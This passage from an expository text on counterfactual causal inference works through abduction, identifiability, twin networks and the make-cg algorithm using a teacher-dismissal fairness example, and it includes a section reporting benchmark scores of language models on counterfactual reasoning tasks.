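No probabilities were necessary, because only one pair of background values fits her file. The equations also allow a shortcut. Substituting the first into the second gives

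Y = 30 + 9A + 0.5U_X + U_Y

so a high-level class adds 9 points to any teacher's rating, and the analyst could simply have added 9 to her 30. In a nonlinear model the effect can differ from one teacher to the next, and then her background variables matter.

Now suppose the rating is missing from her file. Abduction still gives U_X = 2 but no longer determines U_Y. If the two background variables are independent, knowing her U_X doesn't change the mean of U_Y, which is still zero, so her expected rating with a high-level class is 36 + 4 + 0 = 40.

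U_X and U_Y may not be independent. A skilled teacher might both raise test scores and impress the head teacher, so a class that did better than expected is a sign of a favourable U_Y. If the average of U_Y for a given U_X is 0.5U_X, her expected U_Y is 1 and the answer becomes 41.

The equations are the same in both cases, and so are the action and prediction steps. The answers differ because hidden confounding, which would appear on the graph as X ↔ Y, changes what the analyst can infer about U_Y from the test scores. It made no difference while the rating was in the file, because U_Y was then exactly −1 either way. (Confounding does further damage if the analyst has to estimate the equations. A regression of ratings on test scores and class level would put the direct effect of a high-level class at −1 here instead of 4.)

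### Updating many background variables

A realistic model may have dozens of background variables, and their joint distribution can be unwieldy. In a Markovian model, abduction splits into small tasks if the file contains every observed variable. The background variables are independent to begin with, and each enters only one equation. The value of an observed variable, together with the values of its direct causes, therefore restricts only its own background variable:

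P(u | v) = Π_i P(u_i | v_i, pa_i)

Here v is the complete file, and pa_i stands for the values of the variables with arrows into V_i. For the teachers in the firing example, the area determines U_C, the area and class level restrict U_A, and all three recorded facts restrict U_Y.

In a semi-Markovian model, the product has one factor for each c-component instead of one for each variable. If the ratings example includes the arrow X ↔ Y, its c-components are {A} and {X, Y}, and the analyst has to update U_X and U_Y together. This requires knowing their joint distribution, which is much more than knowing the distribution of each one separately. Balke and Pearl make the same distinction between complete models and models that leave out a common cause, and add that in practice only local dependencies are needed.

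Missing data can make background variables dependent even when there is no hidden confounding. Suppose the file contains the low-level class and the rating of 30 but not the test scores. The combined equation then reduces to 0.5U_X + U_Y = 0. The values U_X = 2 and U_Y = −1 satisfy it, but so do 0 and 0, or −4 and 2. If this teacher's class did well in the tests, she must have lost points elsewhere. U_X and U_Y are independent among teachers in general but not among those with a rating of 30, because the analyst has conditioned on the rating, which is a collider.

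### A teacher who kept her job

In the firing example, a teacher's file is usually consistent with a range of background values, so the answer is a probability. As before, U_Y is uniform between 0 and 1, and a teacher loses her job if U_Y is at most the firing rate for her area and class level. Take a teacher in a high-income area who had a high-level class and kept her job. The analyst calculates the chance that she would have lost her job with a low-level class as follows.

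- Abduction: she kept her job, so her U_Y is above 0.0675. It is now uniformly distributed between 0.0675 and 1.
- Action: A becomes low, which raises the threshold to 0.25.
- Prediction: she loses her job if her U_Y lies between 0.0675 and 0.25.

The probability is

(0.25 − 0.0675) / (1 − 0.0675) = 0.1825 / 0.9325 ≈ 0.196

Counting teachers gives the same result. The district has 400 teachers with high-level classes in high-income areas, of whom 27 lost their jobs and 373 did not. If these 400 had taught low-level classes, 100 would have lost their jobs. Those 100 would include the 27 who actually lost their jobs and 73 of the 373 who did not, so the proportion of the 373 who would have lost their jobs is 73/373, or 0.196.

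The method can also compute what share of the teachers who had low-level classes and lost their jobs would have kept them with high-level classes, which the firing rates alone do not determine. The evidence does not include the area this time, so abduction has to update U_C as well. Of these 29 teachers, 25 worked in high-income areas, which raises the probability of a high-income area from 0.5 to 0.86. The teachers in high-income areas have a U_Y of at most 0.25, and those with a U_Y above 0.0675 would have kept their jobs, a share of 0.73. The 4 teachers in low-income areas have a U_Y of at most 0.01 and would have lost their jobs anyway, since the threshold for high-level classes there is 0.02. The overall share is 0.86 × 0.73, or about 0.63.

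U_Y can take infinitely many values, but few of the differences between them matter. Balke and Pearl group background values that lead to the same behaviour into what they call response functions. With two possible class levels and two possible decisions, a teacher in a given area must belong to one of four types:

| Type of teacher | Share in high-income areas | Share in low-income areas |
|---|---|---|
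| Loses her job with either class | 0.0675 | 0.01 |
| Loses it only with a low-level class | 0.1825 | 0 |
| Loses it only with a high-level class | 0 | 0.01 |
| Keeps it with either class | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Every counterfactual about these teachers' jobs can now be computed by adding and dividing shares. Teachers in high-income areas who kept their jobs with high-level classes belong to the second or fourth type, so the share who would have lost their jobs at the other class level is 0.1825 / (0.1825 + 0.75), which is 0.196 again. The zeros in the table come from assuming that a single U_Y sets each teacher's vulnerability under both class levels. Other equations with the same firing rates would give different answers.

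### Why firing rates cannot replace the equations

The three steps do not work for a model that contains only probabilities, such as a 6.75 percent chance of dismissal, without any U_Y. Such models, called causal Bayesian networks, are enough to predict the results of interventions. *Causality* suggests that the three steps work for them too, but Galhotra and Halpern (2024) explain in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* that this is a mistake, and credit the point to earlier work by Beckers.

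The counterexample has a background variable U that is always 1 and a variable Y that copies it. If Y is 1, a coin toss decides whether X is 0 or 1. Suppose we observe that X is 1. With no intervention, the probability that X is 1 should then be 1. But U is always 1, so abduction doesn't change its distribution, and the prediction step repeats the coin toss and gives one half.

The same would happen to the teacher who kept her job if dismissal were a fresh draw at 6.75 percent, with no background variable behind it. The fact that she kept her job would then change nothing in the model. The procedure would give her a 25 percent chance of dismissal with a low-level class, and a 6.75 percent chance with her actual class, even though she kept her job with that class. The three steps work only if all the randomness is in the background variables, where it can stay the same from one world to the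 other.

### Leaving out abduction or postponing it

Without abduction, the calculation gives the result of an intervention on people in general. For the teacher who kept her job, it gives the job-loss rate for all teachers in her area with low-level classes, which is 0.25 instead of 0.196. The error is modest because most teachers keep their jobs, so keeping one is weak evidence about U_Y. The error is much larger for a colleague in the same area who lost her job despite a high-level class. Her U_Y is at most 0.0675, so she would certainly have lost her job with a low-level class too, but the calculation without abduction still gives 0.25.

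Taking the steps in the wrong order also causes errors. Pearl and colleagues show this with a model in which college and professional experience both add to a worker's skill, and salary depends on skill alone. Suppose college adds one unit of skill, experience adds another, and each unit raises salary by 10. Half the workers went to college and, independently, half have experience. The question is how college affects the salaries of workers whose skill is now 1.

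Such workers have either experience without college or college without experience, with equal probability. If all of them had gone to college, half would have a skill of 2 and half a skill of 1, for an average salary of 15. If none had, half would have a skill of 1 and half a skill of 0, for an average salary of 5. College therefore raises their average salary by 10.

The three steps use the evidence before changing anything, because the intervention changes who has a skill of 1. An analyst who intervened first would find that people with a skill of 1 earn 10 whether everybody or nobody is sent to college. College would seem to have no effect, but the two calculations select different people.

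### Changing only the attribute in a record

A popular test of an automated system changes the attribute in a person's record, leaves every other entry as it was, and runs the system again. For the teacher rated 30, this test keeps her class's average at 62 and gives 31 + 4 − 1 = 34, whereas the full counterfactual was 39. The test captures the 4 points of direct effect but misses the 5 points that come through the test scores, because the altered record still contains the scores of a low-level class.

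Keeping the other entries fixed also makes the altered record describe a different teacher, one whose class did unusually badly. High-level classes average 70, so a teacher whose high-level class averages 62 has a U_X of −8, while this teacher's U_X is 2.

A system that does not use the attribute as an input passes this test automatically. The insurer who predicts accidents from a preference for red cars would pass, even though the prediction penalises a racial group for preferring red cars.

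The test is sound when nothing else in the record depends on the attribute, as in the original firing example, where the record contains only the area. It is also sound when only the direct effect counts as unfair, as one might hold about the Berkeley admissions, where applicants chose their own departments.

In other cases an auditor has to recompute the rest of the record. In Makhlouf and colleagues' procedure, the auditor fits a causal model to the data, estimates each person's background variables, changes the attribute, computes the remaining entries and feeds the new record to the system. They describe changing the attribute as straightforward and computing the other entries as the hard part. They understate the difficulty when they write that the only requirement is to know the structure of the causal model, because fitting the model also requires choosing a form for each equation.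 Kusner and colleagues, whose approach they follow, had to assume normal and Poisson distributions.

An example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what such a new record looks like. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) imagine a tax authority that uses income to predict fraud. Income is on a scale from 0 to 1, and N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants:

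I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U_I is 0.2. With the same U_I, he would earn 0.7 as an immigrant. The auditor therefore compares the system's prediction for a local who earns 0.9 with its prediction for an immigrant who earns 0.7. If the auditor changed only Bob's nationality, the comparison would be with an immigrant who earns 0.9, whose U_I is 0.4 rather than 0.2.

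When software makes the decision, the auditor can run it on both records and needs no background variable for the decision. The auditor is uncertain only about the other entries. Valério and colleagues fit a model for each of many possible causal graphs, and each model gives one counterfactual record per person. They summarise the results for a whole dataset with two switch rates. In the tax example, these would be the share of unflagged people whom the system would flag if their nationality were different, and the share of flagged people whom it would then not flag. The original definition of counterfactual fairness averages over P(u | e) rather than using one record per person, so it also works when the evidence leaves several values of u possible.

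### Testing abduction in language models

Researchers have also tested whether large language models can carry out the three steps. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many supposed tests of counterfactual reasoning do not involve abduction. One earlier test asked models to add 27 and 62 in base 9 instead of base 10, which a model can do by following the new rule, without inferring anything hidden.

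Vashishtha and colleagues wrote problems with a hidden quantity that a model has to work out from an observed result. In one, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each, with 14 percent off the price of the trays and an unstated service fee per tray. The total is $353.88, and the question is what 11 trays would have cost. The discounted trays come to $350.88, which leaves $3 in fees, or 50 cents per tray. Eleven trays would therefore have cost $643.28 plus $5.50, or $648.78. A second version of each problem states the fee, which removes the need for abduction and leaves everything else the same. The percentages of correct answers were:

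| Model | Hidden quantity stated | Hidden quantity not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.7 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 39.0 |

They also gave models short computer programs with a hidden input. The models saw the output for one value of the visible input and had to say what the output could have been for another value. Even strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, were 25 to 40 percent less accurate than when they knew the hidden input. On programs with "while" loops, o4-mini gave exactly the right set of possible outputs in 74.4 percent of cases, Claude 4 Sonnet in 46.9 percent and GPT-4o in 4.4 percent. With three hidden inputs, o4-mini fell to 42.3 percent.

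When the models went wrong, their written reasoning showed that some tried every possible value of the hidden input, some assumed an arbitrary value when the problem seemed too complicated, and others got lost in unnecessary distinctions between cases. Larger Qwen models made fewer arithmetic mistakes than smaller ones but were no better at working backward to the hidden input and then forward to the new output.

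Reinforcement learning on simple programs, with rewards for correct final answers, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on new programs of the same kind from 13.9 to 67.8 percent. The model also improved on the word problems, which were not part of the training. Training the same model instead to imitate another model's worked solutions raised its score on simple programs to 59.0 percent, but its score on "while" loops fell from 3.3 to 2.1 percent. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show what current systems can do. Comparing the two versions of each problem is still useful because it isolates the difficulty of abduction.

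Small networks can learn abduction when they train on nothing else. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave networks a series of pairs (x, y) generated by y = βx + u, with β unknown, and asked what y would have been in one of the pairs if x had been x′. A network with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, came close to the lowest possible error. A version without attention layers, which copy information from one part of the input to another, did no better than always guessing the average. The task allows the same shortcut as the teachers' ratings. The answer is y + β(x′ − x), so a network can succeed by copying y and adjusting it, without computing u separately.

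### The cost of exact computation

The formula sums over all values of the background variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Exact algorithms avoid listing them all by dealing with the variables one at a time and storing intermediate results in tables. The computing time depends mainly on the number of variables in the largest table. With the best order of variables, this number is w + 1, where w is the treewidth of the graph. A chain of variables has a treewidth of 1, and densely connected graphs have higher treewidths. For a graph with n variables, the computing time is at most proportional to n × exp(w).

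A counterfactual involves at least two worlds, so the algorithm has to work on a larger graph, called a twin network, which joins the worlds through their shared background variables. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, proved that the treewidth of this network is at most 2w + 1, where w is the treewidth of the original graph. If the variables are yes-or-no and w is 10, the largest table for a question about one world has 2^11, or 2,048, entries, and the largest table for a counterfactual has at most 2^22, or about 4.2 million. Computing a counterfactual therefore takes at most roughly the square of the computation needed to predict an intervention in the same model.

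With N worlds, the treewidth is at most N(w + 1) − 1. The counterfactual indirect effect, which involves three worlds, could need a table with 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, entries in the same example. These are worst cases. In experiments on random graphs with 50 to 300 variables, Han and colleagues found that the width for two worlds was always less than twice the width for one, and often much less. Part of the saving came from algorithms that use the fact that the background variables in a structural causal model determine the observed variables.

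The treewidth limits the number of variables in a table but not the number of values each variable can take. That number can be very large for a background variable that lists every possible response function. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause has 4 response functions, as for the teachers within one area. With two such causes it has 16, and with five it has more than 4 billion. A simple equation, such as the single threshold for U_Y, keeps the number small by ruling out most of the response functions.

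## Why data and a causal graph may not settle a counterfactual

The three-step method needs the equations and the distribution of the background variables. An auditor usually has only records, perhaps some experimental results, and a causal graph based on knowledge of how the district works. Many sets of equations fit all of this. The auditor doesn't need to know which set is true if they all give the same answer to a counterfactual question, but if their answers differ, more data of the same kind will not help. *PC-Fairness* (2019), which brings several causal definitions of fairness under one formula, calls this problem a "critical barrier" to applying them.

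### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the given graph and data. Changing either the graph or the data can change whether the quantity is identifiable. For example, the effect of class level on firing is not identifiable from the district's records if they leave out the area, but it becomes identifiable once the district assigns classes at random and reports the results.

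Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, a reissue of a 2007 conference paper, start from the most information that ordinary experiments could provide. This is P*, the set of experimental distributions produced by all possible interventions on the observed variables. For the teachers, P* would include the firing rates after every possible assignment of classes, and even the results of moving schools to other areas. No district will ever know this much, and if even P* does not determine a quantity, no ordinary experiment will.

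The definition also assumes that the analyst knows the input distributions exactly, which would take unlimited data. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) proposes a test for finite samples, in which a computer searches for an estimation procedure whose error stays within a chosen margin with a chosen probability, given the sample size and a prior distribution over models. A quantity that is identifiable in theory can still fail this test if the auditor has only 50 personnel files.

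Deriving a formula for a quantity from the graph and the input proves that the quantity is identifiable. Two models that share the graph and the input but give the quantity different values are enough to prove that it is not, because any formula would return the same number for both and be wrong for at least one. The earlier comparison between the original firing system and a lottery proved non-identifiability in this way for records without the area.

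An analyst who knows all the parameters of a model, including P(u), can compute any counterfactual, but another model with the same graph and the same data may give a different result. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore use the word "identifiable" loosely when they write that any counterfactual is identifiable if all the parameters are known.

In an example from Balke and Pearl, the same data and causal graph allow two answers to a counterfactual question. Bob goes to 90 percent of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90 percent of those she misses. Tonight neither is at the party. If Bob sometimes misses parties Ann attends for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a deadline, the probability that he would have come tonight if she had is 90 percent. If instead he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, his absence tonight means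 he isn't angry, and the probability is 100 percent.

### Two systems that no experiment can tell apart

In one clear case, an attribute A and a background variable U are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1. The decision is Y = U in the first system and Y = A xor U in the second, where A xor U is 1 if A and U differ and 0 otherwise.

| U | First system, A = 0 | First system, A = 1 | Second system, A = 0 | Second system, A = 1 |
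|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under both systems, half the people in each group receive the decision Y = 1. If an experimenter sets everybody's attribute to 0, or to 1, half of them still receive Y = 1. Setting Y has no effect on A, which still takes each value with probability one half. There are no other experiments, so the two systems have the same P*. Both also fit the graph A → Y.

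Yet the attribute affects nobody's decision in the first system and everybody's in the second. If Y = 1 means refusal, the share of refused people with A = 0 who would have been accepted if A had been 1 is zero in the first system and 100 percent in the second.

The total effect is zero in both systems, and both satisfy counterfactual fairness if the record contains only the attribute. These two criteria are identifiable here, but they do not detect the problem with the second system. The probability of necessity would reveal that problem, but it is not identifiable.

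Neither system has hidden confounding, so the guarantee that Markovian models give for the effects of interventions does not extend to counterfactuals. The decision with A = 0 and the decision with A = 1 depend on the same U, and an experiment shows only one of them for each person. Shpitser and Pearl report that the joint probability of the two decisions is not identifiable from P* on any graph where the attribute directly affects the decision. (They also give a general graphical test for other queries.)

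### The teacher who kept her job

The two coin systems match only because the coins are exactly fair, but the same problem arises in the firing example, where the numbers are less tidy. When a low U_Y made teachers vulnerable with either kind of class, the teacher in a high-income area who had a high-level class and kept her job would have had a 0.196 chance of losing it with a low-level class.

Now suppose one rule is different. In high-income areas, teachers with high-level classes are still fired if U_Y is at most 0.0675, but those with low-level classes are fired if U_Y is above 0.75. This could happen if the system rated teachers of strong classes on pace and teachers of weak classes on patience, and the most patient teachers were also the slowest. Since U_Y is uniform between 0 and 1, 25 percent of teachers with low-level classes are still fired. The graph, the records and the results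 of every experiment are unchanged.

The teacher kept her job with a high-level class, so her U_Y is above 0.0675. With a low-level class she would lose it if her U_Y were above 0.75, and the probability of that is

0.25 / (1 − 0.0675) = 0.25 / 0.9325 ≈ 0.268

In the new model, 100 of the 373 teachers in her position would have lost their jobs with low-level classes, compared with 73 in the original model. The models differ even more about the 27 colleagues fired despite their high-level classes. With low-level classes, all 27 would still have been fired in the original model, but none would have been in the new one.

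A third possibility is that a teacher's vulnerability with one kind of class is independent of her vulnerability with the other. We would then learn nothing from the fact that she kept her job about what would have happened with the other kind of class, and the answer would be 0.25. Other equations give other values, which together fill an interval.

The same change also alters the answer for the 29 teachers who had low-level classes and lost their jobs. In the original model, about 63 percent of them would have kept their jobs if they had taught high-level classes. In the new model, all 25 of those in high-income areas would have kept their jobs, which raises the share to 25/29, or 86 percent.

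### What a two-valued attribute makes possible

Some questions that involve two worlds have the same answer in all these models. One is how many of the 500 teachers with high-level classes would lose their jobs if they had low-level ones, whether or not they were actually fired. If every teacher had a low-level class, there would be 130 firings. The teachers who already have low-level classes account for 29 of these, because nothing changes for them. The other 101 must come from the 500 teachers with high-level classes, a rate of 0.202.

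The general formula for an attribute with two values, a and a′, is

P(Y_a′ = y | A = a) = [P(Y_a′ = y) − P(Y = y, A = a′)] / P(A = a)

For the teachers this is (0.13 − 0.029) / 0.5 = 0.202. The subtraction relies on the consistency rule. Shpitser and Pearl call it a "simple algebraic trick" and note that it works on any graph.

An earlier calculation reached 0.202 by weighting the firing rates in each area, but the subtraction does not require knowing the area. If nobody had recorded it, the auditor could still get the 0.13 from an experiment that assigned classes at random, and the rest from the records. Without either the area or such an experiment, the auditor cannot obtain the 0.13.

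With three or more values, subtraction is not enough. If classes could be low, middle or high, removing the teachers with low-level classes from the total would leave the firings for the other two groups combined. A causal graph can sometimes separate them. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, show that if a set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion, then

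P(Y_a′ = y | A = a) = Σ_z P(y | z, a′) × P(z | a)

This is the weighting by area again, for any number of class levels. They also give a formula for the front-door graph described earlier, where M is the credited improvement in test scores:

P(Y_a′ = y | A = a) = Σ_m P(y | m, a) × P(m | a′)

The first factor comes from teachers who really had level a, so it reflects the neighbourhoods where such teachers work. The second gives the improvement these teachers would have had with level a′.

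On other graphs, the effect of giving everybody the same value is identifiable, but the effect of that change on the people who now have a different value is not. An analyst could then predict what would happen if every class started at the same set level, but not what would happen if every class started ten points above its present level, because that depends on how teachers at each present level would respond to a change.

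Even with a two-valued attribute, the subtraction fails once the evidence includes the teacher's own outcome. Of the 500 teachers with high-level classes, 29 lost their jobs and 471 kept them. We know that 101 of the 500 would have lost their jobs with low-level classes, but not how those 101 are split between the two groups. In the original model, 28 of them are among the teachers who actually lost their jobs, but in the model with the 0.75 rule, only one is. The earlier subtraction worked because the teachers we removed had low-level classes, so we had observed their outcomes with such classes. The remaining 500 all had high-level classes, so we have not observed what would happen to any of them with low-level ones.

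### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid objected in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000) that we can never observe counterfactual quantities or test our assumptions about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He argued that counterfactuals are "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for predicting the effects of actions.

In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, a reply published alongside Dawid's paper, Pearl (2000) quotes what Dawid calls Jeffreys's Law, the principle that models no observation can tell apart should lead to the same conclusions. The two coin systems violate this principle, because one implies that the attribute determined the outcome in every case and the other implies that it did so in none.

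Pearl answers that identifiability already provides this protection, by restricting the questions an analyst may answer rather than the models they may use. He compares Dawid's stricter rule to banning division to avoid dividing by zero. The rule would also exclude questions that people need to ask. Dawid distinguishes "Will aspirin help my headache?" from "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" According to Pearl, Dawid considers the second question, which has the same form as a fired teacher's complaint, valid and important but untestable.

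Pearl thinks a counterfactual claim can be tested. If aspirin cured some people's headaches, those who recovered after taking it should benefit more than average the next time they take it, provided they have not changed. This test works for recurring headaches but is much less convincing for dismissals. A quarrel with the head teacher may be among the unobserved causes (U_Y) of this year's decision but not of next year's, and a teacher who has lost her job does not go through the same decision again.

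Shpitser and Pearl's stronger reply is that one needs a theory of counterfactuals to find out which of them are testable. The figures 0.202 and 0.196 both concern teachers with high-level classes, had they been given low-level ones instead. An experiment can check the first but not the second, and a general ban on counterfactuals would discard both. The theory also shows what further assumptions would make an untestable question answerable. In linear models, for example, every counterfactual is identifiable, so no counterfactual question is metaphysical for someone who can justify assuming linearity.

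The assumption is still difficult to justify. Pearl points out that comparing experimental and observational data can refute some counterfactual assumptions, but passing such a test does not prove them true. No experimental or observational data can distinguish the original threshold rule from the 0.75 rule. The two sides nearly agree in practice, since neither would let an auditor report 0.196 based on the firing rates alone.

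### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Both sides assumed that experiments cannot reach counterfactuals that combine conflicting worlds. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that experiments can reach some of them. It calls a counterfactual distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it by physical actions, measuring all its variables together for each person. The main constraint is that a person can go through each mechanism only once. Even if a decision about a person could be reversed and made again with a different input, the person might have changed in the meantime.

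Besides the counterfactual randomisation of classes described earlier, an experimenter can leave the attribute alone and randomise what a decision-maker perceives it to be. In one example, a camera system issues speeding tickets, and auditors suspect that it penalises cars of certain colours. Colour might also affect speed, because other drivers react to a red car. The auditors want the direct effect of colour on the decision, which requires the nested counterfactual Y_{red, Z_blue}, the decision for a red car driven at the speed its driver would have chosen in a blue one.

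The auditors sample Y_{red, Z_blue} directly by taking footage of a blue car, recolouring the car red and recording the system's decision. The speed in the footage is still that of a driver in a blue car, but the system is shown a red one. Lending drivers cars of random colours does not identify this quantity if speed and the decision share an unobserved cause. The recolouring method assumes that the system gets the colour only from the pixels the auditors changed. Experiments that change the name on a job application work the same way.

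Experimenters can also show different values of the same attribute to two decision-makers. Suppose a college screens applicants with one model for admission (Y) and another for a scholarship (Z), and each model's decision may depend on race (A). The college wants to know the probability that an applicant would pass the admission screening as a member of group 1 but fail the scholarship screening as a member of group 0, P(Y_1 = 1, Z_0 = 0).

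A version of the coin example, based on a proof by Shpitser and Pearl, shows why ordinary experiments may not reveal this. In one case, both decisions equal a shared hidden coin U, and in the other, both equal A xor U. Changing an applicant's race flips neither decision in the first case and both in the second, so an experimenter who assigns race always sees two matching decisions, each favourable half the time. But the probability the college wants is zero in the first case and one half in the second. The experimenter could distinguish the cases by sending the same CV to the two models under names that suggest different races, because the decisions would always match in the first case and always differ in the second.

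Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated such a college. They trained 1,000 pairs of models with a penalty for unequal treatment as measured by ordinary experiments. In nearly half of them, the counterfactual measure of discrimination was still above 5 percentage points. When they varied the names separately and penalised the counterfactual measure itself, nearly all the models met the requirement. Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge that the example depends on the name being the only sign of race in the application, which is most plausible when applications are highly standardised.

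Some counterfactual distributions are not realizable, even for an experimenter who can separately randomise every input to every mechanism. To check a query, one lists its variables and everything upstream of them, noting which world each belongs to. If the same variable appears in two versions, the distribution is not realizable, because one mechanism would have to run twice for the same person. For Y_low and A, the list is Y_low, A and C, with no repetition, so an experiment can produce the figure of 0.202 directly. The question about the teacher who kept her job also includes her actual outcome Y, so it is not realizable, because Y and Y_low are two versions of the same variable. Realizability also depends on the graph. If both college models relied on a single score computed from the name and the CV, the query would need two versions of that score and would no longer be realizable.

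The constraint applies less to software than to people and physical processes. An auditor with a copy of a deterministic scoring program can run it twice on one teacher's file, changing only the class level, and see both decisions, as long as class level does not affect anything else in the file.

*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that data from these new experiments cannot identify the remaining counterfactuals, even indirectly. Without assumptions about the form of the equations, a counterfactual is identifiable only if it is realizable in principle. One of the paper's examples of an unidentifiable quantity is P(Y_a′ = y | A = a, Y = y′), which has the same form as the question about the teacher who kept her job. The additional data can narrow the range of possible answers, but choosing between 0.196 and 0.268 requires an assumption about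 how the same teacher would fare with each kind of class.

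## Building and reducing the counterfactual graph

We calculated 0.202, the firing rate that teachers with high-level classes would face if they had low-level ones, by weighting the firing rates in each area. This is valid only if Y_low is independent of A given C, meaning that once we know the area, a teacher's actual class level gives no further information about Y_low. We usually check such conditions with d-separation, but the causal graph C → A, C → Y, A → Y has no node for Y_low. Removing the arrows into A gives the graph for the world under do(A = low), where the firing node represents Y_low. But class level is constant in that graph, so it has no node for the teachers' actual class levels. We therefore can't check the condition in either graph, because it relates Y_low from the world under do(A = low) to A from the actual world.

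### One copy of the graph for each world

The oldest remedy is the twin network, two copies of the causal graph that share their background variables. Balke and Pearl drew one for Ann and Bob's party, with one copy for the evening as it happened and another for the evening as it would have been had Ann been there. A background variable represents whatever kept Bob away, such as illness or anger, and affects his attendance in both copies.

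For the teachers, the twin network has these arrows:

- actual world: C → A, C → Y and A → Y;
- world under do(A = low): C_low → Y_low and low → Y_low;
- between the worlds: C ← U_C → C_low and Y ← U_Y → Y_low.

U_A points only to A, because the intervention has replaced the other equation for class level with a constant.

Causal graphs usually omit U_Y because it affects only one observed variable. In the twin network, U_Y affects both Y and Y_low, so we can write Y ↔ Y_low to show that they share an unobserved cause. The two-headed arrow appears even though the original model has no hidden confounding.

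The weighting behind the 0.202 requires A and Y_low to be independent given C, which can be checked in the network. C blocks the path through the area, A ← C ← U_C → C_low → Y_low. The path through the actual decision, A → Y ← U_Y → Y_low, is blocked because Y is a collider. The remaining paths also pass through Y as a collider, so the condition holds.

Some questions involve more than two worlds. The counterfactual indirect effect, for example, involves three. In 2005 Avin, Shpitser and Pearl extended the twin network to a parallel-worlds graph, which has one copy of the causal graph for each intervention in the question, plus one for the actual world if the question involves it. The copies share the same background variables.

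### How duplicate nodes mislead d-separation

The twin network has separate nodes for C and C_low, but they are the same variable, because changing a teacher's class does not change her school. D-separation uses only the arrows, so it treats them as two different variables with a common cause.

This does no harm in the check above, but it does if we add one more variable. Let S record whether the school is near the city centre, and suppose S affects only whether the area is high-income, so that the graph gains the arrow S → C. Once we know the area, S has no bearing on Y_low, which depends only on the low-level class, the area and U_Y. So S and Y_low are independent given C. Yet two paths between them remain open in the twin network:

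S ← U_S → S_low → C_low → Y_low

S → C ← U_C → C_low → Y_low

Conditioning on C leaves the path through U_S open, because C is not on that path, and opens the path through U_C, because C is a collider there. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, 2020) describes a case like this one, with two open paths between variables that are in fact independent.

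Two variables that are d-separated in a twin network are independent, but they can also be independent without being d-separated. An analyst who took the two open paths as evidence of dependence would study central and outlying schools separately when there was no need to, and might end up with too few teachers in each group.

Shpitser and Pearl distinguish such hidden independences from numerical coincidences. The equal firing rates for the two class levels are a coincidence, and a slight change in any of the district's figures would make them unequal. S and Y_low are independent given C in every model with the same graph, so a better graph ought to show this independence.

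In this case it is enough to merge the two copies of every variable that the intervention cannot affect. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) uses a twin network with this refinement, and calls the construction of the full counterfactual graph "rather intricate". With S and S_low merged, and C and C_low merged, the two open paths become S → C → Y_low, which C blocks. Whether other copies are duplicates depends on what the question states about the person, and finding those duplicates takes more work.

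### The make-cg algorithm

Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm for removing both kinds of duplicate is called make-cg, for "make counterfactual graph". Its input is a causal graph and a list of events, such as Y_low = 1 and A = high. For a conditional probability, the list contains the events on both sides of the bar. The steps are:

1. Copy the causal graph once for each world in the query, and in each copy delete the arrows into any variable that the intervention fixes.
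2. Let all the copies share their background variables.
3. Go through the observed variables from causes to effects, comparing the copies of each. Two copies are the same variable if they have the same equation and the same background variables, and if each of their other direct causes is either a single shared node or has the same value in both worlds. It does not matter whether a value comes from an observation or from an intervention.
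4. Merge copies that are the same into one node, which keeps the incoming arrows of one copy and the outgoing arrows of both. If the query gives the merged copies different values, stop and report that it is inconsistent.
5. Replace the old names in the query with the name of the merged node.
6. Keep only the variables in the query and their ancestors, which are the variables with a chain of arrows leading to them.

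Steps 1 and 2 preserve the probability because the worlds share their background variables by definition. The combined graph is the causal graph of a single model containing all the worlds in the query.

Merging is safe because an equation always gives the same output for the same inputs. U_C is the only input for both C and C_low, so they are equal for every teacher. No value of U_C puts a teacher's school in a high-income area in one world and a low-income area in the other. The unmerged graph seems to allow this, and merging removes only such impossible combinations. The algorithm has to start with the causes because whether two copies of firing are the same depends on whether they have the same area and class level.

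We can also merge copies whose causes merely have equal values, though this is less obvious. Suppose we want the probability that a teacher has a high-level class, would lose her job with a low-level one and would keep it with a high-level one. The events are A = high, Y_low = 1 and Y_high = 0, and there are three worlds. Y and Y_high have the same area and the same U_Y. The class level for Y is A, which is high in the query, and the class level for Y_high is fixed at high. The algorithm therefore merges Y with Y_high, and the query becomes A = high, Y_low = 1 and Y = 0.

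Y and Y_high differ for some teachers. A teacher in a high-income area with a low-level class and a U_Y of 0.1 loses her job but would have kept it with a high-level class. Because her class is low-level, the query excludes her in either form. The merge is the graphical form of the consistency rule, and it preserves the probability of any list of events that includes A = high, which is all the analyst needs.

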